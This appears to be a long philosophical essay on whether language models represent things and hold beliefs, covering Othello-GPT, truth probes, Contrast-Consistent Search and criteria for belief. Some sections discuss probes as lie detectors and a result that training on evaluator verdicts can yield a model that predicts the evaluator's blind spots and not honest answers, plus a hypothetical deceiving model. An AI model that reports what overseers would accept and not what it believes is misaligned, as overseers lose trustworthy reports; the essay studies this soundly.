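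- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could get the property wrong. Researchers check this by correcting the activations in a case where the network fails, and seeing whether the output improves.

For example, if researchers remove a model's information that the subject of "the man with the children" is singular, the model should become about equally likely to continue with "is" or "are". A switch to the past tense "was" would be the wrong kind of change. In a case of misrepresentation, a model might reject "John danced waltzes across the room" because its activations wrongly mark "waltzes" as a verb. Correcting that error should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

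In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board with 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the colour of the disc on a square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as "C4". The trained network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that open with C5, a quarter of the game tree, still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

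Othello-GPT passes the information test, since the best probe had an error rate of 1.7 per cent. That probe was itself a small neural network, but it wasn't simply computing the board from traces of the moves, because the same kind of probe had an error rate of about 25 per cent on an untrained network.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses the information by making edits to its activations that each changed a single square. They then compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could produce, they averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. Harding's test requires removing the information, and these edits changed it instead, but they do show that the network relies on it. The low error counts also suggest that the edits left the other squares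 unchanged, since changing those would often have changed the legal moves.

The edits also show that the activations can misrepresent the board. An edit can make them encode a disc as black when the list of moves implies that it is white, and the network then predicts moves that would be legal if the disc were black. In one example, the next layer restored the true colour, so the researchers had to repeat the edit in later layers to make the error persist.

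A stricter test would use the network's own mistakes. If it predicts an illegal move because it has encoded a square wrongly, correcting the activations should make the prediction legal. Othello-GPT makes few mistakes, but Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games, and 5.17 per cent of its predictions were illegal.

Yetman leaves out the misrepresentation test and objects to tying representation to success at a task. Someone who always reads her map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but she still has a map.

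### "Black" or "mine"

Li and colleagues also tried linear probes, which compute weighted sums of the activations. These misclassified more than 20 per cent of squares, and the researchers concluded that the network encodes the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been trained to predict the wrong property. When they labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of "black", "white" or "empty", a linear probe was right 99.6 per cent of the time.

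The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and the same rule applies to each. "Mine" here means only that the disc belongs to the player about to move, so an activation direction for "mine" corresponds to black discs on Black's turns and white discs on White's. A linear probe for black and white can identify empty squares but can't reliably distinguish the colours, which probably explains why its accuracy was only about 75 per cent.

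Nanda and colleagues also edited the board by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. After they changed a disc's colour this way, the network averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they erased a disc, it averaged 0.02.

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions, so in that sense they contain the same information. But "mine" corresponds more closely to what the network uses to choose a move, which is a reason to prefer it as the content of the state. The informational theory alone gives no reason to prefer either description.

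Later work supports the finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports a similar accuracy, 99.5 per cent, with the "mine" and "yours" labels, and some success even with a one-layer network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned similar features of the board.

But the network doesn't always compute the whole board before predicting a move. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, most empty squares may be legal moves, so the network may not need to compute the whole board. Editing its representation of the board still changed its late moves as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to combine this representation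 with shortcuts.

Othello-GPT is therefore a strong case of representation, but it isn't clear that it represents anything beyond its text. A computer generated the 20 million games, so there were no physical boards or discs. The board position follows entirely from the list of moves, so a sceptic could accept all of these results and still say that the network represents a complicated property of the list.

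### The octopus and the catapult

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make the sceptical case with a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands talk by telegraph, and a highly intelligent octopus listens in on the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to imitate either person. Then one of the islanders invents a catapult and describes it to the other. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus wouldn't understand what a catapult is, because it has never been able to connect words with things. A model trained only on text seems to be in the same position.

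Goldstein and Levinstein aren't sure what the octopus represents, but they think it could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, much as scientists do about things too small to see. They cite an experiment in which Adam Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from a process with hidden states. The transformers' activations encoded how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far.

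The fact that a model computes a state from text doesn't show that the state is about text. Our visual beliefs depend on signals from the retina, but they are about tables and trees. So the sceptic needs more than the objection that these probabilities, like the Othello board, are computed from the text alone.

Another reply comes from externalism, the view that what a speaker's words refer to depends partly on things outside her head. A person today can refer to Shakespeare without having met him, because her use of the name goes back through other speakers to the poet. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that a model's words might refer in the same way if the model belongs to our speech community. This account would explain how a model could refer to a catapult without having seen one. But it leaves open what would make a model a member of a speech community, and it applies more directly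 to a model's words than to its activations.

Piantadosi and Hill can reply that understanding consists largely in grasping how concepts relate. The octopus could know that a catapult throws stones, that heavier stones are harder to throw, and that a wall may stop them. This reply is more convincing for some concepts than for others. It seems possible to learn nearly everything about square roots from text, but harder to learn what red looks like.

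Goldstein and Levinstein add that the sceptical argument applies only to models trained solely on text, whereas models like GPT-4o and Gemini also process images. In these models, a picture of a cat and the word "cat" can produce related internal states. This connects the model more directly to cats, though the connection still depends on photographs that people took and chose.

### A library or a librarian

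Even if a model's words refer to things in the world, its activations may not. A photocopier can produce a page about Shakespeare without representing him. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to cultural technologies such as libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have already thought. Lederman and Mahowald develop this comparison into bibliotechnism, the view that language models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

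Language models often write sentences nobody has written before, which a photocopier can't do. Lederman and Mahowald defend bibliotechnism against this objection with the example of a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it is meaningful because its words come from meaningful text and the program preserves the structure of the original. A language model is far more complicated, but its output is also intelligible because its training text was. A model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. Producing new and meaningful text is therefore not enough to show that a model has contents of its own.

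New names are harder for a bibliotechnist to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for them and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was important in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody in the training data had used it for him. They also suggest asking a model to draw a picture out of keyboard characters and name its parts. No earlier text could have referred to that picture, because it didn't exist yet.

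If these names refer, a bibliotechnist has to trace their reference to human intentions. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the reference can't depend on the intentions of the people who rated the model's answers, its developers or the person who wrote the prompt, because the names would still seem to refer without those intentions. They find readers' intentions a more promising source, but see a problem with them. Suppose a frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain. English speakers could use the croak to predict the weather, but the croak still wouldn't be a word.

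A bibliotechnist could say instead that the description of Marion Starlight's life, which uses only existing words, determines whom the name refers to. But a description can fit a person without making any particular name refer to that person, because someone usually has to introduce the name for that purpose. If the model had beliefs and intentions, it could have introduced the name itself. Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationists have some reason to accept this explanation, but they don't claim to have refuted bibliotechnism.

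Interventions could provide further evidence. Researchers could look for activations that connect "Marion Starlight" with Robespierre and replace them with activations for Danton, another leader of the Revolution. If the model then attributed events from Danton's life to Marion Starlight, its use of that name would depend on an inner state related in some way to Robespierre. A sceptic might still say that the state concerns only the name "Robespierre", not the man.

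### True, or commonly asserted

Suppose researchers find a vector that is present when a model processes "Paris is the capital of France" and absent when it processes "Lyon is the capital of France". The vector could mean "true", but it could equally mean "commonly asserted", because people assert the first sentence far more often than the second. Harding discusses cases like this, where two properties are so closely correlated that researchers can't change what the activations encode about one without affecting the other. In some of these cases, there may be no fact about which property the activations represent.

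Theories of content differ in how well they distinguish "true" from "commonly asserted". A vector that carries information about truth will usually also carry information about common assertion. Teleosemantics seems to favour "commonly asserted" after pre-training, which rewards a model for predicting what people write, but fine-tuning may favour "true" if raters check answers for accuracy. Inferential role separates the two more clearly. If p is true and implies q, then q is true, even though nobody may ever have asserted q.

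Researchers can therefore test sentences whose truth doesn't match how often people say them. Many people have said that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which is false. Almost nobody has said that 4,817 plus 2,356 is 7,173, which is true. If the vector is present for the sum and absent for the claim about the Great Wall, and editing it changes the model's later inferences, then "true" is a better interpretation of the vector than "commonly said".

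These tests still wouldn't rule out "what a well-informed person would assert", because a well-informed person would get both examples right. That property differs from truth only where well-informed people are wrong or have no opinion, and in those cases researchers usually don't know the right answer either.

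## Is a truth value that can be decoded from a network a belief?

Since 2022, researchers have built probes meant to detect, from a language model's activations alone, whether the sentence it is processing is true. Some hoped to use them as lie detectors, because a model that writes a sentence the probe classifies as false seems to be writing something it doesn't believe. But the probe's output is evidence of belief only if the probe detects truth, rather than something that usually accompanies truth, and the network itself relies on what the probe detects.

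### Probes trained on labelled sentences

Researchers train a supervised truth probe on sentences labelled true or false. They feed each sentence to the language model and record the vector that one of the later layers produces for the last word, which can carry information from the whole sentence. They then adjust the probe until the number it computes from this vector is close to 1 for true sentences and close to 0 for false ones.

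In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained such probes on OPT-6.7b, a language model from Facebook. They used about 6,000 sentences on six topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Alan Turing invented the power loom". To make sure the probes weren't relying on peculiarities of one topic, they trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, with fairly good results.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and added a test in which they negated some of the sentences, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. The ranges below cover probes on three layers.

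| Topic | Original sentences | Negated sentences, with no negations added to training | Negated sentences, after training on the other topic's negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would get a negated sentence right only when it got the original wrong, so it would score about 18 per cent on the scientific facts. The actual probes scored higher than that, but worse than guessing. Even when their training included the original versions of the test sentences and negations from the other topic, they did only somewhat better than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences but not in other sentences.

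Later probes have worked better. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for a single direction in activation space that separates true sentences from false ones. A direction learned from one kind of sentence often worked for others, and it generalised better when they trained on sentences together with their opposites. When they added the direction to the activations for a false sentence, the model became more likely to label the sentence true, so the model was using something that lay along that direction.

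In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation for why probes do poorly on negated sentences. They found one direction that separates true sentences from false ones whether or not the sentences are negated, and another along which true and false sentences swap sides under negation. Training a probe only on sentences without negation doesn't separate the two directions, so the probe tends to learn a mixture of them. If this is right, the poor scores in the table result from how researchers trained the early probes, and don't show that the model fails to separate truth from falsehood.

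Levinstein and Herrmann expected more varied training data to help with negation, but they also objected more generally that a supervised probe learns to predict the labels, and researchers can label only sentences whose truth they know. This excludes disputed claims, such as that raising the minimum wage increases unemployment. Among the remaining sentences, the true ones are nearly the same ones that are easy to verify, that scientists accept and that most people believe. Where a label is wrong, a probe that tracks opinion may score higher than one that tracks truth. Azaria and Mitchell's data, for example, includes the often-repeated claim that humans have five senses, which isn't clearly true.

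### Probes trained without labels

Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to do without labels in 2022, called Contrast-Consistent Search. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. The probe receives the vectors for a statement, x⁺, and its negation, x⁻, and outputs a number for each. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of this loss over many pairs:

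L = (p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The squared difference penalises the probe when its outputs for a statement and its negation don't add up to 1. The squared minimum penalises outputs near 0.5, because otherwise the probe could reach zero loss by outputting 0.5 every time. If the probe outputs 0.9 for the statement and 0.2 for the negation, the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

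The probe's outputs are not the model's credences, because the loss penalizes outputs near 0.5. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 1 but have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the outputs towards 0 or 1, however uncertain the model may be.

A more serious problem is that nothing in the formula concerns truth. Given the statement "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" and its negation, a probe that tracks truth might output 0.02 and 0.98, which gives a loss of 0.0004. If most people would say that the wall is visible, a probe that tracks what most people would say might output 0.98 and 0.02, which gives the same loss.

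Swapping the two outputs for a pair never changes the loss. With 100 pairs, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to pick one sentence from each, and the loss is the same for all of them. What the probe learns therefore depends on which distinction is easiest to extract from the activations. For the same reason, the loss can't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Researchers use whichever reading gives the higher accuracy, so a probe can't score below 50 per cent.

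Levinstein and Herrmann argue that coherence can't single out truth. Requiring the outputs to obey more of the laws of probability would exclude some alternatives, such as whether most people accept a claim, because most people might accept each of two claims without most accepting both. But the opinions of one consistent but badly informed person would satisfy every such law.

Burns and colleagues reported accuracies often above 80 per cent, and slightly higher than those of the models' own answers. But accuracy was 62.1 per cent on GPT-J, the only model they tested with the same basic design as today's chatbots. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b with plain sentences and their negations, the loss was close to zero but accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent. In the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences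 with one. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", even though Levinstein and Herrmann had adjusted the activations as Burns and colleagues recommended to prevent this.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that the problem is general. For any yes-or-no feature of the pairs, some probe that tracks it has zero loss. Suppose half of the texts end with the word "banana" and the others with "shed". A probe that outputs 1 and 0 for every "banana" pair, and 0 and 1 for every "shed" pair, has zero loss. In experiments with film reviews, the probes often learned to detect the added word instead of whether the review was positive.

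Farquhar and colleagues also added the opinion of an invented person, Alice, to the texts, and the probes often tracked it. This result is more troubling for someone looking for beliefs. Representing what each speaker thinks helps a model follow a conversation, so its activations may contain several sets of opinions that look equally like beliefs to an outside observer.

### What an evaluator would say

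A similar problem arises when developers train a model to answer honestly. Suppose they train it to judge whether code is correct, and reward it when its verdict matches a human engineer's. They use only code simple enough for the engineer to judge correctly. A model that reports what it believes can earn full reward, but so can a model that predicts the engineer's verdict. Their answers differ only on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where the developers most need help.

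Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They first consider an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. In this case, a training method that depends only on behaviour and could return any model that performs optimally in training may produce a simulator of the evaluator instead of an honest model. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, then, under some further assumptions, every sufficiently capable model will be a simulator.

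Friedl and colleagues' proof assumes that an AI system's beliefs can be represented as a causal model, which specifies how features of the world influence each other and how probable their values are. An honest answer is the one this model makes most probable, given what the system has observed. The proof also assumes that the system divides the world into the same variables as its developers, is never wrong about what it observes, and understands each question as asking for the value of one of these variables.

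The theorem shows that even if a network had beliefs in this convenient form, rewarding it for correct answers wouldn't guarantee that it reported them. It doesn't show whether networks have beliefs or how likely this failure is. In practice, training might favour honest models, for example if honesty is easier to learn than an engineer's blind spots.

The result covers only methods that depend on behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could use information from inside the network. But a supervised probe seems to have the same problem. A probe for "this code is correct" and a probe for "the engineer would call this code correct" fit the training labels equally well. To choose between these interpretations, researchers need other evidence, such as how the network uses the state that the probe detects.

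### From decodable to believed

Suppose that a probe overcomes these difficulties and tracks truth for every sentence that anyone can check. One could then argue as follows, where p is a true sentence that the network is processing:

1. A probe can decode from the network's activations that p is true.
2. If a probe can decode this, the activations carry the information that p is true.
3. If a network's activations carry the information that p is true, the network believes that p.
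4. Therefore, the network believes that p.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Experiments support the claim that probes can decode truth, at least for simple factual sentences. The step from decoding to information is also sound because, as Harding explained, a probe can't extract more information than the activations contain. But the third premise, that carrying information is enough for belief, fails.

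Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the failure with a man who forecasts share prices by consulting his uncle. The uncle is always wrong, so the nephew predicts the opposite of whatever he says and does very well. The uncle's remarks carry accurate information about prices, and his nephew can decode it. But the uncle doesn't believe his nephew's forecasts, and he buys shares according to his own. A probe is in the nephew's position, since training rewards it for accuracy whatever the network does with the information. (The same two philosophers later made use one of four criteria for belief.)

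### Which decoder?

A printed sentence also carries information about whether it is true, in the sense that a well-informed reader can work this out from the words. So if any decoder counts, the truth value of every checkable sentence can be decoded from the sentence itself. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, which are less able to work out the truth value themselves. But a simple probe can miss information the network contains.

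In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The probes used the model's activations partway through its reasoning to predict its final answer to multiple-choice questions with four options. A linear probe, which read the vector for a single token, was right 31.85 per cent of the time. An attention probe, which reads the vectors for all the tokens so far and learns how much weight to give each, was right 87.98 per cent of the time. A researcher with only the linear probe would have concluded that the model's activations barely indicated its answer.

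The attention probe might have been solving the questions itself. To check this, Boppana and colleagues trained an identical probe on random labels, and it scored 28.24 per cent, about the level of chance. This check is weaker than it looks, because even a capable probe can learn nothing from random labels. Better evidence comes from cutting the model's reasoning short and making it answer at once. On easier questions, which mostly required recall, the model usually gave the same answer it would have reached at the end, so the information was available to the model as well as to the probe. On graduate-level science questions, both the probe and the forced answers started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on.

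Boppana and colleagues use probes to predict a model's answer, and they call what the probes track the model's belief. But a model can be about to give an answer it doesn't believe. If it were instructed to choose option B every time, a probe for its final answer could predict "B" from the start, even if the model believed another option was correct.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) points out that every component that reads a transformer's activations begins by computing weighted sums of them. The network can therefore extract anything a linear probe finds. A transformer can also use attention to gather information from many tokens, much as the attention probe does. This is a good reason to take both kinds of probe seriously and to be more suspicious of decoders that can do things the network can't. But the network may not use all the information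 it can extract.

### Decodable but unused

Some of the clearest evidence comes from experiments with hidden Markov models, which are processes with hidden states like the one Shai and colleagues used. At each step, such a process moves at random between its states and produces a visible symbol. Imagine a machine with two modes. In mode 1 it prints the letter F nine times out of ten, and in mode 2 only twice out of ten. An observer who starts out thinking the modes equally likely and then sees an F should give mode 1 a probability of

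(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

and mode 2 a probability of 0.18. Researchers in this area call these two numbers a "belief state". Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, define it as the probability distribution over the hidden states given the symbols so far. Anyone can calculate it from the letters and the machine's settings. When researchers report that a network's activations encode the belief state, they mean that a probe can recover these probabilities, and this leaves open whether the network believes anything about the machine.

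In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave language models long sequences from processes like this and trained probes to recover the probabilities. To test whether a model used these probabilities, they ran it on one sequence and replaced its activations at one position with those from another sequence. If the model relied on the replaced activations, its prediction for the next symbol should have changed to suit the other sequence. In Qwen-3-1.7B, the replacement had this effect in most layers, even when the researchers changed only the part of the activations that the probe reads.

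In OLMo-2-1B, by contrast, the probe recovered the probabilities accurately, but the intervention failed entirely, even when the researchers replaced the whole vector. A model computes its prediction from the vector in the last layer, so replacing that vector should reproduce whatever the model would have predicted for the other sequence. But Dai and colleagues compared the result with the ideal prediction for that sequence, and OLMo performs poorly at this task. The natural explanation is that OLMo's activations carry the information needed for good predictions, but the model doesn't use it to make them. If a belief must make some difference to what the believer does, this is a counterexample to the premise that carrying information is enough for belief.

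Even a model that does well may not use everything a probe can decode from it. A crude prediction of the next symbol uses only what usually follows the last one. Dai and colleagues decoded this crude prediction from Qwen's activations for two kinds of process. In processes where the last symbol nearly reveals the hidden state, changing the crude prediction in the activations changed the model's output. In processes where the symbols are noisy and the hidden state changes slowly, the same intervention had almost no effect, although the probe was still accurate.

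Interventions can also fail even when the network uses the decoded information. In the noisy process, replacing Qwen's activations in the first three layers didn't shift its predictions, even though the probe could already recover the probabilities there. Later layers may have used attention to retrieve information about the original sequence from earlier positions and overwritten the replacement. The failure shows that the replaced vector didn't determine the prediction, but the same information could have affected it by another route.

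Balcells and colleagues found that decodable probabilities often affect predictions. They tested six models on 40 hidden Markov models, and at the best layers their probes accounted for 83 to 99 per cent of the variation in the probabilities. When they changed the decoded probabilities, the models' predictions generally moved towards what the new probabilities implied. Putting in random probabilities didn't have this effect.

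However, the probabilities of the hidden states determine those of the next symbol, so the interventions might have worked only by changing a representation of the next symbol. Balcells and colleagues also changed the decoded state without changing the next symbol's probabilities, and they detected the change in later layers. They don't yet know whether the change affects predictions of later symbols.

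### Good estimates and bad moves

A network that uses decodable information only a little is a harder case. Sobotka and colleagues had three language models play simple games in which the model and an opponent chose A or B at the same time, over several rounds. The opponent chose A with a fixed probability, which the model had to infer from earlier rounds. A linear probe, reading the activations just before the model chose its move, estimated this probability more accurately than the model did when asked.

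Suppose choosing A earns the model 8 points if the opponent also chooses A and 2 if the opponent chooses B, while choosing B earns 4 and 6 respectively. If the opponent chooses A 70 per cent of the time, A earns an average of 6.2 points and B earns 4.6. A player who believes this and wants points should choose A. Sobotka and colleagues used the probe's estimates to calculate the best move in this way, and found that this move would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34.4 per cent of the possible improvement over choosing at random.

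The decoded estimate did have some influence on the models' play. When the researchers steered the activations towards a different estimate, the models' play moved in the expected direction in around 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This weak influence may not rule out belief, because people also act badly on things they believe, especially when finding the best action takes some calculation.

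Two results favour this second description. The models also failed to make good use of the estimates they gave when asked, and when the researchers wrote the decoded estimate into the prompt, the models' choices changed but their scores didn't consistently improve. Some of the trouble was a preference for the letter A, which can make a player lose points even when its belief about an opponent is correct. The models often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best move, but gave B a much lower probability when B was best.

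The estimate may also have come from the probe rather than the model. Sobotka and colleagues trained a similar linear predictor on the information in the prompt instead of the model's activations. It estimated the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe did, because a good estimate is close to a simple count of the opponent's past moves. The activations contain those moves, so a linear probe could add them up even if the model never does. The 95 per cent figure comes from these estimates, so it may exaggerate how much the models had computed. The predictor did little better than chance for quantities that take more calculation, such as the optimal strategies for both players, so the models had probably computed something about those.

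Sobotka and colleagues use "belief" in the game-theoretic sense of an estimate of something hidden from the player, and accept that philosophers may mean something else. They count whatever a linear probe can decode as a belief, so on their definition a model can have beliefs that don't affect its moves. A functionalist can't accept this definition, because guiding action is part of the role that makes a state a belief. But she still has to decide how reliably a belief must guide action, and whether a bad move is due to a missing belief or poor calculation.

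More capable models may help distinguish these explanations. Outsiders can't read the activations of GPT-5.4 mini, but they can compare its moves with its stated estimates. Sobotka and colleagues found that the gap between belief and action largely closed for this model in games with two possible moves, but reopened in games with three. We would expect this if the model had difficulty working out the best move.

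## Which further conditions would make a decoded state a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for judging whether a state decoded from a language model is a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state that meets them should do roughly what beliefs do in people, and researchers should be able to find and interpret it. The criteria come in degrees, so a state can be more or less like a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that perhaps no state in a language model meets the criteria, in which case they think it would not be very useful to say that the models have beliefs.

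### Accuracy

One condition is accuracy, which requires a decoded state to be right fairly often on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. Beliefs are supposed to help explain why language models do so many things well. If a state often marked false sentences as true, and its errors made no difference to the model's performance, calling it a belief would not help explain that performance.

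If the state marks each sentence simply as true or false, researchers can count how often it is right. If it encodes credences, they need a rule for scoring them. Herrmann and Levinstein ask for a strictly proper scoring rule, under which people who want the best expected score have to report their actual credences. A common choice is the Brier score. In one version, someone who announces a credence of x in a claim earns 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If her actual credence is p, she expects to earn

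p(1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − p)(1 − x²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)²

The last term is zero only when x equals p, so she does best by announcing her actual credence. If her credence is 0.7, she expects 79 cents from announcing 0.7 and 70 cents from announcing 1. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest also including claims whose truth no model could have learned, such as that the Milky Way contains an even number of stars. A probe trained with Contrast-Consistent Search would tend to score badly on these, because its training pushes its outputs towards 0 or 1.

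Herrmann and Levinstein treat accuracy as a starting point for identifying beliefs. The requirement still allows for false beliefs, which people often have. Someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language begins by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. She can discover only later that the speaker is wrong about monetary policy. Davidson and Lewis both thought that interpretation has to rely on some such assumption, which philosophers call the principle of charity. In the same way, researchers could identify a model's belief-like states on easy questions and then use them to find its mistakes.

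One could instead require only that the decoded values be reasonable given the model's evidence. A model trained entirely on lies could then count as having beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein find this position tenable, and think it may suit models trained on specially selected text. But they prefer accuracy because it is easier to test. It is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading most of the good text on the internet. This practical reason suggests that accuracy is evidence of belief in ordinary models rather than part of what a belief is.

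Accuracy alone can't identify beliefs, because researchers can test it only on settled questions, where truth coincides with many other properties. Early probes were accurate on the sentences their designers had chosen but failed on negated sentences.

### Coherence

A coherent set of beliefs has no contradictions, or nearly none. If the state encodes credences, they should obey the laws of probability. For example, the credences in a statement and its negation should add up to 1, and the credence in "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" should never be higher than the credence in "Paris is in France". The decoded value should also be the same for sentences with the same meaning, such as "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". Herrmann and Levinstein add that the state should be rich, meaning that the same decoding method should work for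 logical combinations of sentences as well as for the sentences themselves.

Some accounts require coherence, partly because most theories of rational belief do, and partly because a measurement that changes when the same claim is reworded isn't a measurement of belief. If a probe gave a high value to "Seven is larger than two" and a low one to "Two is smaller than seven", its readings wouldn't show whether the model believed that seven is the larger number.

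Researchers can test coherence even where they don't know the truth. If a probe gives 0.7 both to the claim that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and to the claim that it is odd, the values add up to 1.4 rather than 1, so at least one of them is wrong as a credence.

Perfect coherence would be too strict a requirement, since people don't achieve it. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact coherence in the models it examines, and recommends using the formal theory as a standard and measuring how far models depart from it. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle how large a departure is compatible with belief. Herrmann and Levinstein don't set a threshold either, saying only that human beliefs are coherent enough for the concept of belief to be useful, and that the same could be true of a model's.

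Coherence also fails to single out belief, because the opinions of a consistent but badly informed person would meet this condition. Requiring accuracy as well would exclude those opinions, but not the opinions of someone consistent and well informed.

### Uniformity

Uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way whatever the subject, so that one method of decoding works for cities, numbers and job applicants. If a model used one direction in its activations for every subject, but one end of that direction meant true for cities and false for plants, Herrmann and Levinstein would count this as two methods of decoding. Researchers can test uniformity by training a probe on some subjects and trying it on others.

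A uniform state would let researchers find out what a model believes about questions to which they don't know the answer. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false was different for positive and negative sentences about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity. They also found that probes for more complicated sentences worked better in later layers. That need not count against uniformity if researchers can predict which layers to probe. A model may have to evaluate "A" and "B" before it can evaluate "A and B", and a method that took this into account could still work for every subject.

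Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, and say that what satisfies it will change as methods improve. That makes it the least convincing of the four conditions for belief. If a model represented truths about cities and truths about numbers in unrelated ways, but reasoned well with both, a functionalist would have no reason to deny that it had beliefs about both. Researchers with better tools might find a pattern that today's probes miss, but finding it would not give the model new beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein largely accept this, and say that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation.

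Nor is uniformity sufficient. A direction that marked whether a sentence contained the word "not" could be the same for every subject.

### Use, and the umbrella

The last criterion is that the model should rely on the state when it generates text, as a believer relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein give a toy example in which someone is leaving the house in the rain and wants to stay dry, and the model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Suppose researchers have found a direction along which the model's activations separate true sentences from false ones. The activation for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" lies far towards the true end, and the model recommends the umbrella.

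The researchers push that activation towards the false end. If the model then recommends the newspaper because it offers at least some protection, its advice has worsened in the way we would expect if it had lost the belief. In a second example, they do the same to the activation for "75 is bigger than 50". When asked whether to buy a $50 or a $75 record player to save money, the model then picks the $75 one "because it is cheaper".

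These tests are more demanding than asking a steered model whether a sentence is true. A state that only controlled whether the model wrote "true" or "false" would pass that test, but it wouldn't affect advice about the rain. The kind of bad advice also matters. Someone who thinks umbrellas don't work could sensibly choose the newspaper. If the model recommended the apple or wrote nonsense, the steering would probably have damaged it rather than changed a belief.

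What counts as worse depends on the model's goal. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a deceiver also benefits from true beliefs. A model that wanted the person to get wet would steer her away from the umbrella only if it believed that umbrellas work. Researchers can predict how an edit that changes a subject from plural to singular should affect the verb, but they usually can't predict in such detail how a changed belief should affect a conversation. They could make the test stricter by varying the goal. If the prompt said that the person wanted to feel the rain, a model that believed umbrellas keep people dry should tell her to leave hers at home. The same edit should weaken that advice too.

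The test is also hard to run. The prompt doesn't contain the sentence "Umbrellas help keep people dry", so the model might never compute an activation for it. Researchers could add the sentence to the prompt and edit its activation there, but the model might then be responding to a claim in the text instead of using something it already believed. A full test would have to find where the model represents the fact about umbrellas while it chooses.

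Use isn't sufficient either. A model uses information about grammatical number when it writes "are" instead of "is", but that alone doesn't make the information a belief.

All four criteria apply to a model at a single time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time, partly because philosophers agree less about how beliefs should change than about how they should fit together at one moment.

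### One test of all four

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four criteria. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its results, and on the outputs of single attention heads. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head moves its own selection of information between tokens.

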